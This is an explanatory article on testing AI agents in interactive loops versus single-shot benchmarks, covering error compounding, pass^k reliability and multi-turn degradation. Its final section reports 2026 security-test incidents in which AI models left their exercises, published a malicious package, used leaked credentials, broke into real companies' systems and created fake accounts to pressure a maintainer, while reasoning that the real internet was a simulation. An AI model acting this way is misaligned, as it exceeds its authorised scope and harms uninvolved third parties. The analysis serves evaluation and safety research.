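# Testing AI Agents in Interactive Loops and in Single-Shot Benchmarks

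## What a single reply measures and what a full run measures

Evaluators have usually tested large language models with single-shot benchmarks. The model gives one reply to each text prompt on a fixed list, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores each reply. Evaluators normally send hundreds of independent prompts and average the scores, which is called batch scoring. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defends this method for tasks such as translation and question answering, where the prompt already contains most of what a grader needs to know. The method is easy to repeat and makes it easy to compare models.

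An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It looks something up in a database or edits a file, reads the result, and acts again, so what it reads at the tenth step depends on what it did in the first nine. To test how a model works in this loop, an evaluator has to let it run in a real or simulated environment, which is called interactive evaluation. Interactive evaluations and single-shot benchmarks can produce different results for the same model.

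### The agent loop

The model is only one part of an agent. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, builds its prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. In Codex this includes standing instructions (generally called the system prompt when placed ahead of a conversation), definitions of the available tools, a note on permissions, the current folder and finally the user's message. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the context, and sends the longer text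 back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message instead of requesting a tool. Bolin notes that hundreds of tool calls may come before that message.

Evaluators usually add their own stopping rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, allowed the agent at most 30 actions per run and ended the run when the simulated customer sent a stop signal.

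*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the agent as a closed loop in which the model has direct access only to the part of the agent's state that the harness puts in the context. The harness can also shrink that part. When a Codex conversation grows too long, for example, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction.

### One rule, two tests

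A hypothetical customer-support agent for an online shop has the rule "verify identity before any refund" in its system prompt. This is an ordinary rule. The retail policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for their simulated shop also requires the agent to authenticate every customer at the start of the conversation.

In a single-shot test of this rule, the evaluator sends the model the system prompt and one customer message: "My headphones arrived broken. Please refund them." The model replies that it is sorry and must first confirm the customer's identity, which counts as a pass. The evaluator repeats the test with 500 rewordings of the request, gets similar replies to all of them, and reports a pass rate of 100%.

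In the table below, the same model runs with working tools and a simulated customer. Each row shows one step, which is one output from the model and the tool result or customer reply that followed.

| Step | The model's output | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the email address on the account | The customer gives it |
| 2 | Calls the account search | One account matches |
| 3 | Calls the identity check | "Code sent to phone on file, awaiting code" |
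| 4 | Asks for the code | The customer's phone is in another room; can the order be returned at all? |
| 5 | Looks up the order | Headphones, $80, delivered nine days ago |
| 6 | Looks up the returns policy | Returns accepted for 30 days |
| 7 | Tells the customer the order qualifies | "Great, the left side is dead. I'd like the money back." |
| 8 | Asks where to send the money | To a new card; the customer gives the number |
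| 9 | Calls the refund tool | Error: reason missing |
| 10 | Calls the refund tool with the reason "defective" | Refund of $80 processed |
| 11 | Calls the confirmation tool | Email sent |
| 12 | Tells the customer the refund is on its way | The customer says thanks and leaves |

The customer never supplied the code. The model started the check at step 3, the conversation moved on to other things, and by step 9 the refund looked like the natural next step. None of the 500 prompts included a check that had been started and left unfinished, because the evaluator did not think of that situation. The model got into it through its own earlier actions, in particular by continuing without the code at step 5.

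### What each score averages over

The difference has a compact formal statement. Write $\pi$ for the model, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a context. A single-shot score is

$$S(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the reply, $r$ the grade, and $q$ the collection of prompts the evaluator chose. A different model gives different replies, but $q$ stays as it was.

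For a run, the thing to average over is the trajectory $\tau$, the ordered record of everything that happened. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) writes the score as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\,[\,R(\tau)\,]$$

where $R$ is the grade for the whole trajectory. The subscript on $p_\pi$ carries the point. If $h_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $a_t$ the model's output there, the probability of a trajectory is

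$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(h_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

with $P$ standing for the tools, the customer and the harness. The evaluator controls $h_1$. After that, the model's own outputs help to decide which contexts it meets. The same paper draws the practical consequence: recorded runs of one model are not a representative sample of another model's runs, and a plain average over them gives a badly biased estimate.

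As a hypothetical example, suppose two models always refuse a request for an immediate refund, but both wrongly issue one half the time when an identity check is pending and the conversation has moved on. Model A gets into that situation in 20% of its runs. Model B tends to wait for the code and gets there in 2%. Model A then breaks the rule in 10% of runs and model B in 1%. This tenfold difference appears only in full runs, because in single-reply tests both models score 100% on prompts without a pending check and 50% on prompts with one.

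Xuan and colleagues count a test as interactive only if what the system meets next depends at least partly on its earlier behaviour, and this dependence matters for the judgement. A ten-message dialogue with every customer line written in advance fails that condition. The number of messages therefore does not make a test interactive, and even a single tool call can meet the condition if its result changes what comes next.

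The gap between single-step and full-run scores can be large. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model had to reach a target viewpoint through a series of moves. One trained version matched the reference action on 72.1% of single steps drawn from a fixed set, but it succeeded in 9.4% of full runs, where it made all the moves itself, about thirty per run. Part of that gap comes from small errors growing over many steps. The paper also gives a cause that fits the formula above. The model had trained only on situations that an expert's moves led to, so it had never learned to recover from the other situations its own moves led to.

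In conversation, too, a model's result can depend on whose earlier turns it is given. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dialogues in which a simulated user's requirements build up or change. It then took cases where two models had received opposite verdicts, gave one model the other's whole conversation, and scored only the receiving model's final reply. When a model that had failed received the conversation of one that had passed, 62.5% of verdicts became passes. In the opposite direction, 60.4% became fails. No verdict changed when a model got its own earlier conversation back, so chance variation in the final reply probably doesn't explain these changes. The rates would be lower across all cases, because these were chosen for disagreement. On 200 matched cases, the average pass rate differed little, at 32.5% with a fixed history and 36.5% in live conversation.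 Fixed histories may therefore be good enough for estimating a rough average, but much less reliable for judging how a particular model does in a particular case.

A batch of opening prompts also cannot measure how a model handles follow-ups, because it contains only first requests. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested nine models in conversations with tools and follow-up questions, and all nine did worse on the follow-ups than on the first request.

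Rankings can also change with the number of user messages. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated developer revealed information over up to eight messages. After one message, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 31.9% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra 12.5%. By the eighth, GPT-6-Astra led by 81.9% to 76.4%. On 42 separate tasks that were fully described at the start, Fable led by 78.6% to 61.9%. The reversal is fragile, because GPT-6-Astra's final lead is four tasks and *UserSWE* counted some refusals by Fable as failures. The disappearance of the 19-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Even the one-message scores come from full runs of the loop, because the agent edits the code before it replies. In this literature, "single-turn" often means one message from the user and many steps by the agent.

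### The reply, the final state and the trajectory

After a run, an evaluator can grade the reply (the last message to the user), the final state of the environment (the files or database records the run left behind), or the trajectory (the sequence of steps the agent took). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference between the first two with a flight-booking agent that ends the conversation by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

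The refund run passes on the first two. Its last message is polite and true, and if the evaluator's scenario has a genuine customer who is owed $80, the final database is correct. The database would look the same if the customer were a thief who knew the victim's email address. Only the trajectory shows that the agent issued the refund without completing the identity check.

Yao and colleagues saw this problem in their own benchmark. They checked whether the final database matched the one correct result and whether the agent's messages contained the required information. They conceded that passing might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a good run, because an agent could issue a return without the confirmation that the policy requires. They accepted this weakness to keep the check fast and objective.

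Grading the trajectory also takes care. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that lists required tool calls, including an identity check and a refund. A grader that looks only for the presence of those calls would pass the run in the table, since the model did call the identity check, at step 3. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents often find good routes that the designer did not foresee. This is sound advice for most tasks, but the refund rule requires the identity check to come before the refund, and the final state does not record order. Here, the grader need only require that a successful identity check precede every refund call, which leaves the agent free to do everything else in its own way.

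The shop could also build the rule into the refund tool, so that the tool returns an error until the check is complete. Yao and colleagues did this for some rules and left others to the agent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, likewise separates the calls an agent can make from the calls policy allows. Enforcing the rule in the tool makes the shop safer, but a grader that looks only at completed refunds then can't tell whether the model tried to skip the check.

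In many tests, an agent works interactively but is scored as if it had given a single answer. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, an agent may spend a long time reading files, editing them and running programs, and then the grader runs a test suite on the final code. Xuan and colleagues found that benchmarks across the field record whole trajectories and then reduce them to one success label. This is fine when the claim is about whether the agent completed the task. For example, a shop can count refunds to learn how often they reach customers, but it can't tell from the count whether the agent checked the customers' identities.

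### Delivered, followed, and making a difference

Suppose the evaluator does grade the trajectory, and the agent completes the identity check before the refund in 96 of 100 runs. Concluding that the instruction works involves three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Delivery means that the instruction was among the tokens (the units of text a model reads) in a given call. A rule typed into a settings page may not reach the model, because several layers of software sit between them. Compliance means that the agent's behaviour agreed with the instruction, which a trajectory can show. The effect of an instruction is the difference in the rate of a behaviour with and without it, all else equal. If the agent completes the check in 96 runs out of 100 with the rule and 94 out of 100 without it, the rule's effect is about two percentage points.

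An agent may comply with a rule it never received. For example, it may check identities because its training made that a habit. In the run above, the model might have asked for an email address without any rule, simply to find the account. An agent may also receive the rule and break it, and a grader who sees only the broken rule cannot tell whether the agent received it. If it did, the remedy is a better model or a clearer instruction. If the rule was never delivered, the software needs to be repaired.

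Yao and colleagues ran a version of the with-and-without comparison on models that are now old. They deleted the whole policy document from the system prompt and measured task success again. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, and they inferred that most of its successes came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellation are hard to guess, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 completed 10.8% of the airline tasks with the policy and 9.6% without it, so the effect of the same kind of instruction depends on both the task and the model. These figures cannot give the effect of any single rule, because the comparison counts completed tasks rather than broken rules, and the document explains procedures as well as forbidding things.

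## How errors accumulate over many steps

An error rate that looks negligible on single replies can spoil most long runs. In the simplest model, an agent fails at each step with probability $e$, whatever happened before, and one failure ruins the whole run. Its chance of getting through $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success})=(1-e)^n$$

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise the 100-step figure to 90%. On a batch of 500 single-shot prompts, the same improvement would mean four or five fewer failures on average.

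The formula is good for a first estimate, but real agents rarely fit its assumptions. The model in *Where to Look* was 72.1% accurate on single steps. If every departure from the reference action had made the run fail, the model would have reached its target in about one of every 18,000 thirty-move runs. It actually did so in 9.4% of runs, so many of the departures must have been harmless or correctable.

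### When one mistake leads to others

Dependence between steps can also make things worse. Suppose an agent is either on track or off track. While on track, it slips with probability $e$ at each step. While off track, it gets back with probability $r$. Over a long run, the share of time it spends off track settles at

$$\frac{e}{e+r}$$

If the agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step ($e$) and, once off track, a 50% chance per step of getting back ($r$), it is off track about 2% of the time. If $r$ is 10%, it is off track about 9% of the time. If the agent never gets back, 63% of runs are off track by step 100, matching the simple formula. A single-shot test with clean prompts estimates $e$ but gives no information about $r$. The refund agent went off track at step 5, when it moved on without the code, and never got back.

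*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this problem for models that learn by copying an expert. The usual method trains the model to predict the expert's actions in situations from the expert's recorded runs. When the model acts for itself, it may reach situations that never occurred in those runs.

Their result covers a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $J(\pi)$ be the model's expected total cost, $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, and $\epsilon$ the probability that the model's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave it, the result is

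$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal argument for why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, $T$. It assumes the worst case, in which a model never gets back on course after one slip. The model slips at the first step with probability $\epsilon$ and then makes errors on up to $T$ steps. It first slips at the second step with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ and then makes errors on up to $T-1$ steps. Summed over every possible first slip, the expected number of errors grows roughly with $T^2\epsilon$ until it nears the maximum of $T$.

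With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model that never recovers from a mistake makes an average of 4.9 wrong moves in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong moves. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The bound describes a worst case and is often too loose to be useful. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which means only that the model could fail at every step. But in some problems, errors do grow with the square of the length. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model errs 1% of the time when it reads the correct previous item. When it has to read its own previous output instead, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 items, according to the formula they quote.

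The theorem doesn't fit a language-model agent exactly, because the agent usually has several acceptable actions at each step rather than one expert's choice, and its training may have included its own runs. So we can't use the theorem to predict the refund agent's failure rate. But the reason for the gap still applies, because the shop's 500 prompts, like the situations the expert encountered, contain none of the agent's own mistakes.

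Ross and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. Suppose the evaluator measures $\epsilon$ on the situations the model itself reaches, and that after any single wrong action, an expert who took over would incur at most $u$ more loss than if the action had been right. Then the model's extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. If an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant, and this bound grows in proportion to the length of the task. If some mistakes are irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again. The refund agent can correct a mistyped email address in a step or two, but it may never recover a refund paid to a thief.

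Their training method, DAgger, applies the same idea. The model acts, the expert labels the situations the model reached with the right actions, and the next round of training includes these examples. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, even a model that can query the expert this way can do no better than one that only copies the expert's demonstrations.

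Self-driving researchers ran into the same problem years before today's agents. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer a simulated car. They compared each model's steering error on recorded expert drives with the share of trips it completed when it drove the car itself. Among the half with the lowest steering errors, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Of two models with similar steering errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

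The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from cameras angled to the left and right, and small disturbances to the expert's steering. These recordings included views a car might have after drifting off course. A fixed test can become much more informative if it includes situations that follow a mistake. The shop could do the same by adding prompts with unfinished identity checks, though its evaluator would first have to learn that such situations arise. The driving result comes from simulation and old models, but *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still says it is unclear how well tests on recorded data reflect performance on the road.

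### Repeating the same task

The calculations so far concern steps within one run. A business also needs to know whether an agent that handled a request correctly today will handle the same request correctly tomorrow. For this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench: the chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$ and the attempts are independent, then

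$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_i\,[\,p_i^{\,k}\,]$$

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with $k$, while pass^k falls or stays level.

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task. An erratic agent and a predictable one could both succeed in 80% of runs. The erratic agent would succeed 80% of the time on every task, while the predictable agent would always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail on the rest.

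| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |

The erratic agent's pass^4 is $0.8^4$, or 41%, while the predictable agent's stays at 80% because repeating a request doesn't change its result. A customer who makes one randomly chosen request has an 80% chance of success with either agent, so a higher pass^k doesn't make an agent better for every purpose. If a program can check each answer and retry freely, as with code that has a full set of tests, the erratic agent is far more useful. For refunds, where the first attempt may move money, the predictable agent is easier to manage because the shop can find out which requests it fails on and send those to staff.

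In practice the evaluator doesn't know $p_i$ and has to estimate it from a few runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs on a task, the τ-bench estimate of pass^k for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, only one of the five possible groups of four has no failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 20%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fourth power would give 41%, but on average this method overstates pass^k when there are few runs.

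GPT-4o's results on the retail tasks, now mainly of historical interest, show how much a single attempt can overstate an agent's reliability. Its average success rate was about 61%, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded on all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, and about 61% if it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others.

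Newer models still vary between runs of the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and work with files. One of their consistency measures scores each task as $(2p_i-1)^2$, where $p_i$ is the task's success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Scores were low across the models, even though the evaluators set randomness to zero wherever they could. Average success had improved much more than consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models may vary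 more because they can solve a task in more ways.

They also excluded 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Average success was markedly higher on the other 26. The errors make older airline scores less reliable, including those in the comparison with and without the policy document. They also affect pass^k, because a correct agent can fail a task with a wrong answer key every time, which makes a fault in the benchmark look like a predictable weakness of the agent.

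### Instructions spread over a conversation

An agent's contexts also depend on how its user explains the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user gives the same information in pieces rather than all at once. The study split instructions from existing single-shot benchmarks into "shards". In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his house, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value, one at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message, and the model under test could answer or ask questions after each.

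The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software services, solving elementary maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents. Each model also faced two single-message conditions, receiving either the original instruction or all the shards at once as a bulleted list. The bulleted list was included to check whether the rewording itself did harm. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm.

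Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores in the split conversations were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on the maths problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on calls to software services. The scoring even favoured the conversations, because the model could answer after every message and Laban and colleagues counted its best answer.

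The researchers ran every instruction ten times in each condition to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When instructions were split across a conversation instead of given in a single message, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In split conversations, a model's scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points.

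Aptitude and unreliability need careful interpretation because a run on four of the six tasks scores either 0 or 100. An instruction that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs therefore gets 100 for both. If a model goes from ten successes to five, its aptitude doesn't change, so a small drop in aptitude can accompany a large drop in average success. The distinction is still informative, because it shows that models could often complete the same split instruction on another attempt and that most of the decline was in consistency, as with the erratic agent.

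Laban and colleagues trace the problem partly to premature answers. Models proposed full solutions before they had the information, filled the gaps with guesses, and still relied on those solutions after the user had supplied the facts. This resembles Kääriäinen's example, since the model's faulty earlier output becomes an input to its later output.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Repeating all earlier shards in every message improved results by 15–20% but did not restore single-message performance. Results improved by about 1% when the system prompt warned the model that information might arrive gradually. Setting the randomness to zero still left unreliability at about 30 in split conversations, because a small early difference could send two conversations in different directions. Laban and colleagues recommend that users start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message,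 which removes the faulty history.

The simulated user was unrealistic in that it always supplied every necessary fact and handed facts out in smaller pieces than most people would. The size of the pieces may matter less than it seems, because in a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped sharply when the user split an instruction into just two parts. Laban and colleagues think their controlled conversations probably understate the problem, since real users also misunderstand, lose patience and leave things out. But all the models they tested are now old, and none had to carry out a long task with tools.

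### Requests that change

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Tack, Laban and Neville repeated the comparison with newer models and harder conversations. Their simulated user could reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task (booking a restaurant instead of finding one). They wrote each conversation backwards from an existing benchmark problem, so that by the last message the user wanted exactly what the original problem required and the benchmark's own grader could score the final answer.

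The main test used each type of change twice, in conversations of up to seven user messages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models, first with the original problem in one message and then with the changing request.

| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
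| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

The maths result is the most reliable. It covers 200 problems per model, and all nine models lost between 16% and 23% of their original score on problems they could almost always solve in one message. The bug-fixing column covers only 50 tasks. GPT 5.5 solved three fewer of these, and DeepSeek V3.2's score did not drop.

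GPT 5.1 scored zero after using up the 100 tool calls that the harness allowed per user message, mostly on searching and reading files. Its score therefore doesn't show that it can't fix bugs. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 also scored zero. Tack and colleagues had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which tended to reach it, so the models were not tested under equal conditions. Scores like these depend on the harness's limit as well as on the model.

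Some types of change did much more harm than others. On maths, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when the user only revised them and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 lost 21 points when the user revealed problems from the same source piece by piece. Newer models may therefore cope much better with gradual disclosure in simple maths, although the two studies split their problems differently. But revealing details still did harm in search, where on its own it lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, a larger drop than with all three types of change together.

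Tack and colleagues also checked whether models lost track of the request or failed to act on it. On the database tasks, they restated everything the user currently wanted at each message. With task switches alone, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for the original single message. The restatement thus recovered about two thirds of the loss on these 100 tasks. The older messages and answers still in the context may have caused the rest. The scripts may also have added to the difficulty, because the simulated user mentioned only what had changed, and after a switch even a careful human reader might wonder which earlier details still applied.

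### Recovery through feedback

Interaction can also raise a score because it gives the agent information about its mistakes. In the refund run, the error message at step 9 led the agent to add the missing reason at step 10. A single-shot test of tool calls would have recorded a failure at step 9 and stopped there.

Current models are good at this kind of repair. In some runs, Rabanser and colleagues deliberately introduced tool faults, such as failed logins and error responses, at a fixed probability of 20%. Most models did nearly as well as they had with working tools. If each call had a 20% chance of failing and no failure could be repaired, only 11% of ten-call runs would succeed, so multiplying single-call success rates would badly underestimate these agents.

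In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues go further and argue that single-shot benchmarks severely underestimate what models can do. They used 55 programming tasks, each divided into requirements that build on one another, such as loading a dataset before training on it. Under this kind of scoring, a model that fails an early requirement also loses credit for every later one that depends on it. After the first attempt, a second model acted as an interviewer and gave hints based on the program's output and errors, and the first model revised its work.

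The scores support the argument only in part. With GPT-4.1-mini as interviewer, the average share of requirements met after hints rose from 50.6% to 58.9% for o4-mini and from 46.8% to 54.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but barely changed for o3-mini. It fell from 55.0% to 45.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 35.5% to 6.6% for GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to reproduce a complete program when revising. With a weaker interviewer, most models gained little.

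The interviewer could also see a reference solution, and one of its hints named the exact function, dataset and configuration to use. The clearest gains across models came on requirements about datasets and the software environment, where a missing name can block everything else. Some of the improvement therefore reflects how well a model follows specific directions. That ability is useful, and a single-shot test would miss it, but it differs from noticing and repairing a mistake without help, and an agent at work usually has no interviewer who knows the answer.

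Which mistakes an agent can repair depends heavily on which ones its environment reports. The refund agent got an error message about the missing reason but none about the incomplete identity check, so nothing prompted it to go back for the code. If the check had been built into the refund tool, a second error message at step 10 would have given the agent a chance to recover from that mistake too.

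## How a run's history changes the model's judgement

Feedback helps an agent only if the agent reads it correctly. In the middle of a long run, a model can misread evidence that it judges correctly when shown it alone. The best-documented examples come from security tests that went wrong in 2026.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Evaluators often test a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models left such exercises and got into real systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't list the systems the models were allowed to attack.

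In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. When the environment shut down an internal research model's target, the model concluded that the internet around it was a replica and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, repeatedly tried to abandon the task with a command that didn't work, and eventually broke into a third party's machine.

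The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

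Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents in July. It treated them as mainly operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as part of the simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their stated beliefs.

### The same evidence, alone and during the run

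Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones at all. It took each tool output from the PyPI run, showed it to a separate instance of Mythos 5 without anything that had come before, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The separate instances labelled 79% of the outputs as likely real. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly did so for about 1% of actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72%, and for the other 27% it didn't address the question. (Anthropic counts three clear cases. In a run of about 1,880 actions that would be nearer 0.2%, so the percentages probably come from a subset.)

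Context was not the only difference between the two conditions. The separate instances answered a direct question, while the model in the run wrote whatever its task seemed to require and sometimes did not say whether the output was real. Those silent cases can explain only part of the gap. Even if Mythos 5 would have called the output real in all of them, its share would have risen to 28%, far below 79%. The 72% is harder to interpret, because some of these labels may have involved little judgement. A direct question makes a model weigh two possibilities, but a passing phrase such as "the sim's payment page" may simply repeat the name the model has been using.

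The model in the run also had information that the separate instances lacked, since the prompt had described a simulation. That gave it a legitimate reason for doubt, and Bayes' rule shows how much doubt it could justify. If $E$ is the evidence,

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid E)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{real})}{P(E\mid\text{simulated})}$$

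Suppose the prompt says the network is simulated, and a model trusts it so much that it starts with a 1% probability that the network is real. The model then sees ten independent outputs, each twice as likely to come from a real network as from a simulated one. Its estimate should rise to 91%. But if the model assumes that the designers built a perfect replica of the internet, every realistic output is just as likely inside the simulation as outside it, so no amount of such evidence changes the estimate.

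Mythos 5 moved towards this second position. After finding many real internet domains, it referred to "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. But hardly any exercise would include a working copy of the internet, so the model should have given this explanation a very low probability from the start.

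Anthropic could strengthen the comparison by also showing separate instances the outputs of a run that really was simulated and measuring how often they call those real. If they did so nearly 79% of the time, the original figure would mostly reflect a general tendency to call outputs real. The main finding would still hold in a weaker form, because the model in the original run hardly ever judged the outputs behind the 79% figure to be real.

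The result for the internal research model is less one-sided. Anthropic examined the part of its run in which it was testing whether the internet was real. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. The model in the run judged 31% that way, called 24% ambiguous and 38% a sign of simulation, and took no position on 7%. Because this model was already considering the question, the two conditions were more alike than they were for Mythos 5, but the result depends more on how the uncertain cases are counted. If every ambiguous or silent case counted as "real", the in-run figure would be 62%, close to the 66% from separate instances. Much of the difference may therefore come from the model's reluctance to commit to "real" rather than from misreading the evidence. Its original conclusion was also repeatable. Anthropic replayed this part of the run many times,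 and the model concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of the replays.

### The same question at different points in the run

Anthropic also paused the recorded Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Asking directly every time removes the main weakness of the first comparison. The table gives approximate percentages of answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact.

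| Part of the run | Acknowledged possible impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan (action 70) | 88% at the peak |
| Up to action 170 | 60% |
| Action 250 | 15% |
| From there to the first compaction (action 870) | 5–25% |
| Between the compactions, including publication of the package (action 1,400) | Near 0% |
| Just after the second compaction (action 1,690) | 40% |
| Rest of the run | 30% |

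Some of the early decline might be reasonable, because trying to register an email account does less damage than publishing malicious software. That difference can't explain the answers around action 1,400, when the model published the package and outside machines installed it. By then the model had far more evidence that the internet was real than at action 70, yet it almost never acknowledged a possible impact.

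Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 of the run's actions. The first compaction replaced the statements made before it with a summary, which may have kept the conclusion that the environment was simulated. The model may then have relied on that conclusion, much as the models that Laban and colleagues studied relied on their own premature answers.

A compaction changes only the text the model sees, so the sudden rise from near zero to 40% at the second compaction probably came from the new text. The first compaction had the opposite effect, and two compactions in a single run are too few to show what makes a summary help or hurt.

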